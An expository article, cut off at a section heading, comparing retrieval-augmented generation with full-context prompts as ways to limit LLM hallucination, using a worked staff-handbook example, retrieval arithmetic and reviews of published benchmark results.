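# Retrieval-augmented generation and full-context prompts as ways to limit hallucination

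## How documents get into a prompt, and how a model can still go wrong

A large language model writes text piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of everything before it. Its developers set its parameters during training, and after that it can use newer or private facts only if someone puts them into the prompt. The prompt is all the text the model reads before it answers, including instructions, any documents, and the question. A closed-book answer is one the model gives from training alone, with no documents supplied.

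Organisations that build assistants for staff, customers or patients usually want more reliable answers than closed-book ones, because models invent things. The obvious remedy is to supply documents that contain the facts, which is commonly done in two ways. A full-context prompt is a fixed template that contains the same complete set of documents for every question. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), named in a 2020 paper, searches a document collection for each question and inserts the passages it finds into the prompt.

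With either retrieval or a full-context prompt, an answer can be wrong because the text that holds the answer never reached the model or because the model misused it. Scoring only final answers cannot distinguish these failures, as Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their review, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*. The two failures also need different fixes, since a better search engine does not help a model that misreads its documents.

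### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is a fluent statement by a model that is false, or that the supplied text does not support. Using one word for both has caused a good deal of confusion. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the word to machine translation research, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Summarization researchers then used it for any part of a summary that the source document did not support, even a true part. As models grew more capable, the word came to cover false statements as well. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) uses "factuality" for agreement with the world and "faithfulness" for agreement with the source. An answer is therefore faithful if the text in the prompt supports it, even if that text is false.

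An answer can match its source and still be false if the source is out of date. In 2025 public broadcasters put news questions to four AI assistants, and the *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) collects examples of the errors. When the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked what NATO does, Microsoft's Copilot replied that the alliance had 30 members and that Sweden had not yet joined. The answer matched the 2023 CBC story that Copilot cited, but Sweden had joined in 2024, bringing the alliance to 32 members. Checking the answer against the cited story would not have revealed the error.

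ChatGPT made the opposite mistake for the Finnish broadcaster Yle, contradicting a correct source. In May 2025 it said Francis was the current Pope, although he had died and the source it cited named his successor, Leo XIV. Both examples come from the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), in which journalists from 22 broadcasters judged more than 3,000 answers. They found a significant issue in 45% of them, counting missing context and poor sourcing as well as false statements.

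The remaining combination is a claim that is true but unfaithful to the prompt. *FaithBench* (2024), a benchmark for summaries, gives an example: if the passage in the prompt says that water has a smell, then "water is odorless" is a hallucination by the faithfulness standard, even though it is true. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the prompt places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, a user asks where he lives, and the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might call that a hallucination, while someone who studies general question answering might not. Liu and colleagues want evaluators to specify the body of facts they are judging against and the rule for which source takes precedence when two disagree. An instruction such as "use only the handbook below" is one such rule, and it makes the handbook the authority even where it is out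 of date.

*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the two standards. Under the faithfulness standard, an answer counts as a hallucination if it contains any claim that the reference text does not support. Under the factual standard, it counts only if a claim contradicts the reference or a specific detail, such as a date or a name, is untrue. The two standards agree on a bare correct answer, a wrong answer, and a correct answer with a false detail added. They disagree on a correct answer with a true detail that is missing from the reference, which only the faithfulness standard counts as a hallucination.

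That looks like a corner case, but it moves the numbers. The team had a human annotator label 900 answers for factual errors and then had seven language models judge the same answers. For most pairings of judge and answering model, agreement with the human labels improved once the judge's instructions asked about factual correctness instead of support in the reference. So a claim that some technique cuts hallucinations by 40% means little until the reader learns which standard the graders applied. (For systems that answer from documents, Valjakka and colleagues accept that faithfulness is often the right one.)

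Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models make unsupported statements instead of admitting ignorance because of how developers train and grade them. Most tests penalise expressions of uncertainty, so a model that guesses scores better than one that admits it is unsure. Builders who want a model to abstain, or decline to answer when support is missing, generally have to ask for this in the prompt.

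### Putting everything in

Take an invented company with a staff handbook of 50 pages. An employee asks how many unused days of annual leave she can carry into next year, given that she works 60% of full-time hours. The right answer is three, and it takes two sections of the handbook to get there. Section 4.2 allows full-time staff to carry over five days. Section 4.6 scales every leave limit to a person's hours. A full-context prompt for her question looks like this, with dots for the parts left out:

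```
Answer the question using only the handbook below. Name the
section that supports each statement. If the handbook does not
settle the question, reply only: "Not in the handbook."
```

HANDBOOK (complete)
1.1 Probation. New staff serve a probation of six months. ...
...
4.2 Carrying over leave. Full-time staff may carry up to 5
unused days of annual leave into the next year. Carried days
expire on 31 March.
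...
4.6 Part-time staff. Leave limits shrink with hours. Staff who
work 60% of full-time hours get 60% of each limit.
...
5.1 Sick leave. Unused sick days do not carry into the next year.
...
14.3 Returning equipment. ...

QUESTION
I work 60% of full-time hours. How many unused days of annual
leave can I carry into next year?
```

The prompt includes the whole handbook instead of passages chosen for each question, so the model has everything the handbook contains on the subject. Only the last lines of the prompt change from one employee to the next.

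A prompt can hold only a limited amount of text. Models read text in tokens, units of roughly three quarters of an English word, and providers bill by the token. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can read at once. In 2024 the AI company Anthropic advised developers to put their whole knowledge base in the prompt and skip RAG if it came to less than 200,000 tokens, about 500 pages. At that rate the 50-page handbook is about 20,000 tokens and fits easily. The records of a hospital or the case law of a country would be too large.

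The fixed layout avoids most of the work of processing the same 20,000 tokens again for every question. A model's internal calculations for a stretch of text depend only on that stretch and the text before it. *CacheGraft* (2026) describes a prompt as a fixed preamble, a document and a question, in that order, and concludes that the calculations for the preamble and document are the same whatever the question. A provider can therefore store and reuse them. *Don't Do RAG* (2024) builds a method on this called cache-augmented generation. The method loads all the documents in advance and answers from the stored calculations, which removes the delay of searching and the risk of picking the wrong passage. The paper recommends it for collections of limited size.

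The order matters. If a developer put the question before the handbook, every stored calculation after it would be useless for the next employee.

Stored documents also go stale. *Enhancing Cache-Augmented Generation (CAG) with Adaptive Contextual Compression for Scalable Knowledge Integration* (2025) notes that the model doesn't see edits to the underlying documents until someone rebuilds the cache. A search system has the same problem if nobody updates its store, but someone can update it by replacing a single passage. When text near the top of a full-context prompt changes, the provider has to recompute everything below it.

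### Searching first

In RAG, much of the work happens before anyone asks a question. Software cuts the documents into chunks, passages of a few hundred tokens, and builds an index, the searchable store of those chunks. The simplest method cuts after a fixed number of tokens, with some overlap between neighbouring chunks. It is fast, but Tang and colleagues observe that it often cuts in the middle of a thought. In the handbook, a cut might leave the heading "Part-time staff" at the end of one chunk and the 60% rule at the start of the next, so the second chunk no longer shows whom the rule applies to. One fix, which Anthropic named Contextual Retrieval, is to have an inexpensive model read each chunk along with the whole document and write a short note explaining where the chunk fits.

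For each chunk a second kind of model then computes an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. When a question arrives, the same model turns it into a list of numbers too, and the system looks for the chunks that lie closest. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For a question vector $q$ and a chunk vector $d$,

$$\cos(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{|q|\,|d|}=\frac{\sum_i q_i d_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i d_i^2}}$$

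The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The bottom divides out their lengths, so only direction counts. The score is 1 when the directions are identical and 0 when they are at right angles.

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, none of which has a readable meaning, but three invented numbers are enough to show how ranking works. Suppose they roughly represent time off, carrying over, and working hours, and the embedding of the employee's question is (2, 2, 1). The length of this vector is the square root of 4 + 4 + 1, which is 3.

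| Chunk | Vector | Dot product with (2, 2, 1) | Length | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 Carrying over leave | (3, 4, 0) | 6 + 8 + 0 = 14 | 5 | 14 / 15 = 0.93 |
| 5.1 Sick leave | (3, 1, 0) | 6 + 2 + 0 = 8 | 3.16 | 8 / 9.49 = 0.84 |
| 4.6 Part-time staff | (3, 0, 4) | 6 + 0 + 4 = 10 | 5 | 10 / 15 = 0.67 |

The system passes the model the top-k passages, the k highest-ranked ones, where the developer chooses k. With k = 2, the model gets the carry-over rule and the sick-leave rule. The sick-leave rule doesn't help this employee, and the part-time rule, which is needed to answer her question, ranks third and is left out. The ranking worked as designed, because the sick-leave passage resembles the question more than the part-time passage does, since it is also about unused days and next year.

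Many systems run keyword search alongside embedding search because the two fail in different places. The standard keyword method, BM25, raises a passage's score for each word it shares with the question. Rare words add more than common ones, repetitions add less and less, and long passages score lower, other things being equal. BM25 cannot connect "vacation" with "annual leave", but it works well on names, identifiers and code. Tang and colleagues cite a study in which an off-the-shelf BM25 search beat three popular embedding-based ones.

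Reciprocal rank fusion, a common way to merge the two rankings, gives each passage 1/(60 + rank) from each list and adds the results. Suppose keyword search ranks the part-time passage first, because "60%" and "hours" are rare in the handbook, the carry-over passage second, and the sick leave passage third. The carry-over passage, first in one list and second in the other, gets 1/61 + 1/62 = 0.0325. The part-time passage gets 1/63 + 1/61 = 0.0323, and the sick leave passage gets 1/62 + 1/63 = 0.0320. The right two passages now rank highest, but the margins are so small that a slightly different wording of the question could change the order.

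Many pipelines add a reranker, a second, slower model that reorders the passages found by the first search. An embedding model processes the question and the passage separately, while a reranker typically reads them together, so it can rank a passage about sick days low for a question about annual leave. Rerankers are too slow to run over a whole collection. *When Retrieval Succeeds and Fails* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes the typical compromise, in which a fast first pass collects a hundred or more candidates and a reranker keeps a few. The reranker cannot recover a passage that the first pass missed. Anthropic reported that Contextual Retrieval cut the number of failed retrievals by 49%, and by 67% with a reranker added. These are relative cuts, and the number of users who get a wrong answer depends on the failure rate that remains.

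The system then assembles the prompt:

```
Answer the question using only the passages below. Name the
section that supports each statement. If the passages do not
settle the question, reply only: "Not in the passages."
```

PASSAGES (found by search for this question)
4.2 Carrying over leave. Full-time staff may carry up to 5
unused days of annual leave into the next year. Carried days
expire on 31 March.
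4.6 Part-time staff. Leave limits shrink with hours. Staff who
work 60% of full-time hours get 60% of each limit.

QUESTION
I work 60% of full-time hours. How many unused days of annual
leave can I carry into next year?
```

The two prompts are nearly the same apart from the middle, and so are their instructions to stay within the text, cite it, and abstain if it is insufficient. These instructions are only more text for the model to process, and it can fail to follow them. A correct citation also doesn't prove much about where an answer came from, because, as Tang and colleagues point out, a model may produce an answer it could have given without the text and attach a suitable source to it.

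The pipeline above runs once, in a fixed order, so a poor first search harms every later step. More elaborate versions search again after checking the first results, let the model choose its own searches (agentic retrieval), or follow links between entities in a graph. These methods are meant to raise the chance that the needed text reaches the prompt, but they take longer. Tang and colleagues quote timings for Adaptive-RAG, a system that sorts questions by difficulty: 0.35 seconds per question with no search, 3.08 with one search, and 27.18 with several rounds.

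### What "needed" means

Developers often describe RAG as giving the model only the text it needs. "Needs" can mean at least three things here. Text is relevant if it is about the subject of the question, sufficient if it contains enough to answer the question, and minimal if it is sufficient and removing any part would make it insufficient. In the handbook, section 4.2 alone is relevant but insufficient, because it sets a limit only for full-time staff. Sections 4.2 and 4.6 together are sufficient but not quite minimal, because the sentence about 31 March could be removed.

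Search engines rank text by something close to relevance, but a relevant text may not contain enough information to answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a question and its supplied text as having sufficient context if and only if there is a plausible answer to the question given the information in the text. The reader may not supply missing links. For example, a text that says Bob's mother was born in New York does not settle where Bob was born. It would if it also said that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. Ambiguity can also make a text insufficient. "Ali lives in Paris" does not settle which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas, but a further sentence about Ali taking the train from Paris to Marseille does.

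Under this definition, text is sufficient if it gives a plausible answer, even a wrong one. The 2023 news story about NATO, for example, was sufficient context for the question of how many members NATO has. Joren and colleagues chose this definition so that a system can judge sufficiency while it is running, when nobody has the true answer. In their trial on 115 deliberately hard examples, a language model sorted sufficient from insufficient text with 93% accuracy.

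A missing exception is harder to catch than a missing fact. Suppose section 4.2 had omitted "full-time" and read "Staff may carry up to 5 unused days". The passage would support a plausible answer, five days, and would pass a test of sufficiency. The model would give that answer faithfully, with an accurate citation, and only someone who had also read section 4.6 would see the mistake. Handbooks, contracts and statutes often state a general rule in one place and its qualification many pages later.

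Some systems check within the search loop whether the retrieved text is sufficient, and the model answers only after the check has passed. *S2G-RAG* (2026) trains a judge to make this check. On HotpotQA, a test whose questions often require facts from more than one Wikipedia passage, the judge had a false-positive rate of 6.44%, so it seldom passed insufficient text. It also called for another search in 31.60% of the cases in which the text was already sufficient. This balance of errors is reasonable if a wrong answer is worse than an extra search.

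### The case for inserting only what is needed

Cost is the first argument people make for RAG. With five chunks of 300 tokens each, a RAG prompt for the handbook carries 1,500 tokens of documents against 20,000 for the full text, a ratio of about 13 to 1. Reusing stored calculations narrows this gap. Willison's *Introducing Contextual Retrieval* put the price of cached tokens on Anthropic's service in 2024 at around a tenth of the normal price. At that rate, leaving aside the expense of filling the cache, the full handbook costs as much as 2,000 ordinary tokens. That is only a third more than the five chunks, and the company has no index to build and maintain. Cost is therefore a weak reason to choose RAG for a handbook, but a strong one for large collections, such as one of 500 pages, where the ratio is about 13 to 1 even with the discount.

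Distractors, meaning supplied text that is not needed, may also lead the model to a wrong answer. Wang and colleagues reason that every passage in the prompt influences what the model writes, so an irrelevant one can end up in the answer. They also reason that models may overlook useful text in the middle of a long prompt. Experiments with increasingly long inputs have measured such effects. In the handbook, the obvious distractor is the sick-leave rule, which could lead the model to answer "none".

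Answers based on short prompts are also easier to check. A manager who doubts the answer "three days" can read two paragraphs in half a minute. The toolkit on news answers has examples that are harder to check, including an answer from the assistant Perplexity that came with 19 links but referred to only three. The two paragraphs are enough to check that the answer follows from them, but the manager has to go back to the handbook to check that the search left nothing out.

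All of this assumes that the search finds the needed text. Before there is an answer, no component of the system can identify that text for certain. The system relies on a similarity score and on chunks that somebody cut before the question existed. Fetching more text makes it more likely that the needed passages arrive, but it also lets in more distractors. Wang and colleagues describe this dilemma in terms of recall, the share of the needed passages that the search returns, and precision, the share of the returned passages that are needed. In the embedding ranking above, k = 1 gives a precision of 100% and a recall of 50%. With k = 2 both are 50%. Only k = 3 brings recall to 100%, with a precision of 67%, but it returns every passage in the table.

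### Counting the errors

A short piece of arithmetic puts the two approaches on one scale. Every question falls into one of two groups, depending on whether the text in the prompt was sufficient. The overall chance of a wrong answer is the chance in each group, weighted by the size of the group:

$$P(\text{wrong}) = P(\text{sufficient})\,P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{sufficient}) + P(\text{insufficient})\,P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{insufficient})$$

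$P(\text{sufficient})$ is how often the right text reaches the model, and $P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{sufficient})$ is how often the model answers wrongly despite having that text. The last factor, $P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{insufficient})$, is how often it answers wrongly when the text is insufficient and it should have abstained. This rate is below 100% because the model sometimes abstains and sometimes gets the answer right from its training.

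In an example with invented numbers, a retriever delivers sufficient text for 80% of questions. The model errs on 5% of those and on 60% of the rest, so its total error rate is 0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.04 + 0.12 = 0.16, or 16%. Three quarters of the errors come from the questions where the retrieved text was insufficient. A full-context prompt over the same documents always contains sufficient text, provided the documents hold the answer. Even if the extra text raised the model's error rate from 5% to 12%, the full-context prompt would still produce fewer errors than retrieval.

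If a better retriever returned sufficient text 95% of the time, the total would fall to 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.0775, about 8%, and RAG would be ahead. The two approaches break even when the retrieved text is sufficient for about 87% of questions. Whether a given system is above or below that threshold depends on the documents, the questions and the model, and the only way to find out is to measure.

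Better abstention can reduce errors as much as better retrieval. If the retriever stays at 80% but the model abstains often enough to err on only 20% of the questions with insufficient text, the total error rate is 0.04 + 0.04, again 8%. Users would notice that this system declines to answer many more questions than the one with the improved retriever, though the formula doesn't count refusals as errors. Whether that is acceptable depends on who is asking. With no change to the model, even a perfect retriever would leave the 5% of errors that the model makes with sufficient text. Joren and colleagues found such errors in real systems and concluded that better retrieval alone cannot solve the problem. Outdated documents also contribute to these errors, whether a search retrieves last year's handbook or a full-context prompt includes it.

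The factors are also linked, because the easiest way to make the retrieved text sufficient more often is to raise k, which brings in more distractors. If the retriever has to return so many passages to reach 95% that the model's error rate on sufficient text rises from 5% to 10%, the total error rate is 0.095 + 0.03 = 12.5%, slightly worse than with the full-context prompt. A full-context prompt can be seen as RAG with k equal to the number of chunks.

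## Answers with and without retrieved text: the first systems and today's models

Supplying documents is worthwhile only if a model makes fewer errors with them than without them. The direct way to test this is to ask a model the same questions both ways and grade the answers. The researchers who named RAG did roughly this in 2020, and others have since repeated the comparison with different models and graders.

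### The model that gave RAG its name

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, built RAG as one trained model, whereas developers today usually assemble it from ready-made parts. Its retriever turned a question into an embedding and compared it with the embeddings of 21 million passages, each 100 words long, from a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Its generator, a language model called BART with about 400 million parameters, then wrote the answer. For a question $x$ and a possible answer $y$, the version called RAG-Sequence computes the probability of the answer like this:

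$$p(y\mid x)\approx\sum_{z\,\in\,\text{top-}k} p_\eta(z\mid x)\prod_{i=1}^{N}p_\theta(y_i\mid x,z,y_{1:i-1})$$

The answer has $N$ tokens, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the generator produces token $y_i$ given the question, one passage $z$ and the tokens already written. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer given that passage. The passage's weight, $p_\eta(z\mid x)$, grows exponentially with the dot product of the question's and the passage's embeddings, so the closest matches get most of the weight. The formula then sums the weighted results over the top-k passages. This is an approximation because an exact sum would include all 21 million passages.

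Suppose an employee asks when carried-over leave expires, and the retriever gives the handbook's carry-over rule a weight of 0.8 and its sick-leave rule 0.2. The generator writes "31 March" with probability 0.9 when given the carry-over rule and 0.1 when given the sick-leave rule. The total probability of that answer is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If the weights were swapped, it would be 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26.

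Training pushes this total up for the correct answers in a set of question-and-answer pairs. Giving more weight to passages that make the correct answer likely raises the total, so the retriever improves without anyone marking the right passage, though it had already learned from marked passages in two question sets. The team adjusted only the generator and the part of the retriever that embeds questions, because changing the part that embeds passages would have meant rebuilding the index repeatedly. On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, joint training raised the development-set score from 41.2% to 44.0%. Replacing the retriever with BM25 keyword search cut it to 31.8%.

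The generator in this formula reads one passage at a time, so it would never have the carry-over rule and the part-time rule together, and the part-time employee's question needs both. A second version, RAG-Token, reweights the passages for every token, so different words of an answer can draw on different passages. When the team gave it "Hemingway" and had it write a quiz clue, it named two novels, using a different passage for each. But the passages mattered mainly at the start of each title, which shows that part of an answer can come from the model's training even with retrieval. Given only the words "The Sun", BART completed the title "The Sun Also Rises" from training.

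On the Natural Questions test set, RAG-Sequence's answers exactly matched a reference answer 44.5% of the time. The closed-book model T5, with 11 billion parameters, scored 34.5%, or 36.6% after extra training designed for recalling facts. RAG-Sequence's generator was less than a twentieth of T5's size, but it scored about eight points higher than the better T5 because it could search Wikipedia. The gap was much smaller on WebQuestions, where RAG-Sequence scored 45.2% and the better T5 scored 44.7%. Exact matching rejects right answers in unexpected wording, so these scores don't translate directly into rates of hallucination.

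Human judges compared the factual accuracy of 452 pairs of quiz clues, with one clue in each pair written by BART alone and the other by RAG-Token, which adds retrieval to BART. They judged RAG-Token's clue more factual in 42.7% of pairs and BART's in 7.1%. Both clues were good in 11.7% of pairs and both were poor in 17.7%, and the judges reached no majority in the rest. Retrieval clearly improved factual accuracy but did not always prevent errors.

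The most informative test used 82 political offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018. The researchers asked questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?" and swapped the retriever's copy of Wikipedia without changing the model.

| Wikipedia copy searched | Correct for 2016 leaders | Correct for 2018 leaders |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 70% | 4% |
| December 2018 | 12% | 68% |

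The answers followed the documents, so replacing the index can update a system without retraining it. But a system with an old index will name the old president, and even with the right copy of the index, about 30% of the answers were wrong.

### Rating the replies of a chatbot

A year later, Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021), in *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*, tested retrieval in open-ended chat, where the system must find something worth saying as well as a fact. They used conversations from Wizard of Wikipedia, in which one of the two speakers can look things up, and tested on topics absent from the training data. The baseline was BART without retrieval, and the other models added Wikipedia search to BART in different ways. One of these, fusion-in-decoder (FiD), processes each passage separately but lets the generator draw on all of them at once as it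 writes.

Researchers from the team's own laboratory rated 100 responses. They counted a response as hallucinated if some of it was factually incorrect or a mixture of ideas, which is closer to the factual standard than to faithfulness. They also noted whether each response contained some correct knowledge and whether they found it engaging.

| Model | Passages | Hallucination | Some correct knowledge | Engaging |
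|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, no retrieval | 0 | 68.2% | 34.1% | 85.5% |
| RAG-Sequence | 5 | 9.6% | 94.9% | 71.2% |
| RAG-Token | 5 | 17.0% | 93.2% | 77.4% |
| RAG-Token | 25 | 21.5% | 88.7% | 81.9% |
| FiD with a RAG-trained retriever | 5 | 7.9% | 96.1% | 78.0% |
| FiD with a RAG-trained retriever | 25 | 19.8% | 81.4% | 81.4% |

The best system reduced hallucination from 68.2% to 7.9%. The paper's introduction calls this a reduction of "over 60%", which matches the difference in percentage points; the relative reduction is 88%. When asked about the footballer Thierry Henry, BART without retrieval answered that he was born in 1931 and played for England's youth teams. RAG-Token correctly gave his birth year as 1977 and his nationality as French. The FiD model added that he was the current manager of Monaco, which was true when the team's copy of Wikipedia was made but false by the time of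 the study.

The exact figures should be treated with caution because the raters were colleagues of the people who built the systems and could presumably tell which replies came from the model without retrieval, since they saw the retrieved passage that best matched each reply. With at most 100 replies per model, the gap between 17.0% and 21.5% may well be due to chance, but the drop from 68.2% is too large to explain that way. In both pairs, fetching 25 passages went with more hallucination than fetching five, and Shuster and colleagues concluded that adding many documents can do harm.

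However, BART was a weak baseline by today's standards. A 400-million-parameter model contains little information about topics its training did not cover, so search can improve its answers a lot.

### What current models do without documents

Current models know far more, but they still guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a closed-book test that measures both whether a model recalls facts and whether it abstains when it doesn't know enough (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). The current version has 3,000 open-answer questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*).

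In November 2026 Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave a "hallucination rate" of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for its cheaper sibling, GPT-6.2 Sol, both at their highest effort setting. The figure is easy to misread. It does not mean that 59% of Astra's answers were false. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the rate as

$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect}+\text{partial}+\text{not attempted}}$$

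The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model answered wrongly, answered only partially, or said it did not know how to answer.

The two readings differ widely for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which has the highest accuracy on the test, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as its description suggests, then about 12% of Fable's answers were wrong and it abstained or answered partially on about 9%. Its hallucination rate would then be 12/21, or about 57%, although only about 12% of all its answers were wrong.

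Conversely, a model can get a low rate by often declining to answer. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest rates, at 4% each, followed by LFM3-1.7B at 8%. LFM3-1.7B is a tiny model that presumably can answer few of the questions correctly and declines most of them.

Models have improved quickly on this test. When it appeared in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, so the other 36 gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones. The best score was 13. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's later rate of 59% doesn't mean that OpenAI's models got worse, because Artificial Analysis had removed questions that had become too easy before then.

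Anthropic has also published closed-book results, from a multilingual quiz on facts, in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a system card is a developer's report on a model's tests). According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of that document, the model was wrong on 12.1% of questions and answered "Unsure" on 55.2%. By the formula above, its rate would be at most 18%. The questions differ from those in AA-Omniscience, so this does not rank the model against Astra, but answering "Unsure" more often than answering wrongly is the behaviour one would want from a model that has no documents to consult.

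A RAG system that answers from a company's handbook depends little on the model's recall of public facts, but the model's tendency to guess matters whenever the search doesn't return the answer. The closed-book rate is only a rough guide to that tendency, since an instruction to abstain may reduce guessing.

### With web search switched on

Web search is RAG with the internet as the document collection. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it used real ChatGPT conversations to measure how often its models err with search available. Its *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives three figures for each of four models.

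| Model, web browsing enabled | Incorrect claims | Replies with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

All four models could search the web, yet their error rates differ almost threefold. Access to the facts was evidently not enough to prevent errors, though the models may also have differed in how often and how well they searched. "Enabled" means only that a model could search, so it may have answered many requests from training. Another chart, OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, covers public tests that call for long factual answers. On these, gpt-5-thinking made false claims at a rate of 1% or less, and the worst model in the chart reached 5.7%.

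These charts cannot show how much of the accuracy came from search, because they contain no results for the same models without it. Comparing the 4.5% with a closed-book figure such as Astra's 59% would be misleading, because the first is a share of all claims and the second is a share of failed questions. ChatGPT users also ask many easy questions, whereas Artificial Analysis removes easy questions.

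Laboratories' figures also depend on conditions that readers cannot always check. Fortune reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) that OpenAI had raised some of GPT-6 Astra's published test scores. According to a note on the model's launch announcement, the scores were the highest at any effort setting. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told the magazine that OpenAI does not always properly explain in the system card how it ran its evaluations.

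### Eighty questions and a database of facts

In a small experiment at An-Najah National University in Nablus, described in *Reducing Hallucinations in Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Wikidata-Based Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Alsayyed, Khelfa and Hawash tested the same model on 80 questions with and without retrieval. They used a compressed version of Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters, a 2024 model well behind the current leaders. Each question required several connected facts. For example, to find the capital of the country where Albert Einstein was born, a system has to identify his birthplace, then the country it is in, then that country's capital.

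The facts came from Wikidata, a public knowledge graph that links entities by named relations such as "place of birth". The model itself looked up each name in the question, chose the right entity from a list of candidates, and fetched the properties it needed. If these were not enough, it could write a database query or read up to 8,000 words of the entity's Wikipedia page.

Three automatic graders then compared every answer with a reference that the team had compiled by hand, mostly from Wikipedia. The graders were a scoring model from the company Vectara, a detector from AIMon Labs, and a general language model with grading instructions.

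| Grader | Factual with retrieval | Factual without retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Vectara | 62 of 80 (77.5%) | 31 of 80 (38.75%) |
| AIMon Labs | 48 of 80 (60%) | 26 of 80 (32.5%) |
| Language model as judge | 60 of 80 (75%) | 31 of 80 (38.75%) |

Retrieval roughly doubled the number of factual answers with every grader, but the remaining hallucination rate ranged from 22.5% to 40% depending on the grader. The team's breakdown for Vectara's grader implies that retrieval corrected 34 of the 49 answers that had been wrong, but introduced errors into three that the model had got right without it.

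The team calls its results exploratory because it tested only 80 questions. But the retrieval system corrected 34 of the baseline's answers and spoiled three, which is very unlikely to be luck. The narrowness of the test seems a bigger problem. An AI wrote the questions, which the team then reviewed and corrected, and they are of a kind that suits a knowledge graph. The references also came mainly from Wikipedia, which the retrieval system could read and the baseline could not. Vectara's grader gives higher scores to answers worded like the reference, so some of the retrieval system's advantage may come from phrasing.

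A fourth check measured faithfulness by comparing each answer with the search results. The designers meant every part of an answer to rest on retrieved content, but only 54 of the 79 answers checked (68%) met that standard. Five of the 25 unfaithful answers passed all three of the other graders, so they were probably true and drawn from the model's training. Each of the other 20 was marked as a hallucination by at least one of those graders. In the one case outside these 79, the model ignored its tools and declined to answer.

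Alsayyed and colleagues examined the failures and found that long chains of steps caused the most trouble. The model would follow most of the steps but miss one, and still produce a plausible answer. Some other "errors" were arguably the graders' fault. The model might name one of an organisation's several founders while the reference answer listed another, or a historically correct country name might not match a modern one.

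### Which errors retrieval can reach

Retrieval helps most when the model lacks a fact. The fact may be recent, like the name of a new president, private, like the carry-over rule in a company handbook, or obscure. In the study by Shuster and colleagues, overlap with the relevant knowledge fell by 14% for plain BART and by 8% for a retrieval model when the topics went from familiar to unfamiliar.

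Other errors occur even when the prompt contains all the necessary facts. Suppose the part-time employee asks on 10 April whether she can still take her three carried-over days. The handbook passage says that they expire on 31 March, and the model has to infer that this date has passed. If it fails to, retrieving the passage again won't help.

In medicine, such errors may be the larger share. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim et al., 2025) tested 11 models on seven tasks covering medical reasoning and the retrieval of biomedical information. Physicians audited the hallucinations that remained and traced 64 to 72% of them to failures of causal or temporal reasoning rather than gaps in knowledge. An example of a temporal failure would be blaming a drug for a symptom that began before the patient took it.

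That share depends partly on how hallucination is defined. The study counts logically inconsistent output as well as false and unsupported statements, so it includes mistakes that a narrower definition would leave out. The boundary isn't fixed either, because a model doesn't need to reason its way to a conclusion that a document already states. A clinical guideline might say which side effects appear in the first week, for instance, but patient records rarely state such conclusions.

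The models' results fit the physicians' view that missing knowledge was not the main problem. The four models with specialised medical training gave hallucination-free responses 51.3% of the time at the median, against 76.6% for the seven general-purpose models. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, significantly reduced hallucination in 86.4% of the comparisons. It raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 87.6% to more than 97% without any new documents.

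## What unneeded text does to a model's answers: tests with ever longer inputs

Shuster and colleagues saw more hallucination when their chatbot read 25 passages than when it read five, but they could not tell why from their experiment. To isolate the effect of unneeded text, researchers build inputs that always contain the needed text and change only the rest. This holds P(sufficient) in the error formula at 100%, so they can measure how P(wrong | sufficient) changes as the input grows. That change matters most for a full-context prompt, which includes a lot of unneeded text with every question.

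### Hiding a sentence in filler

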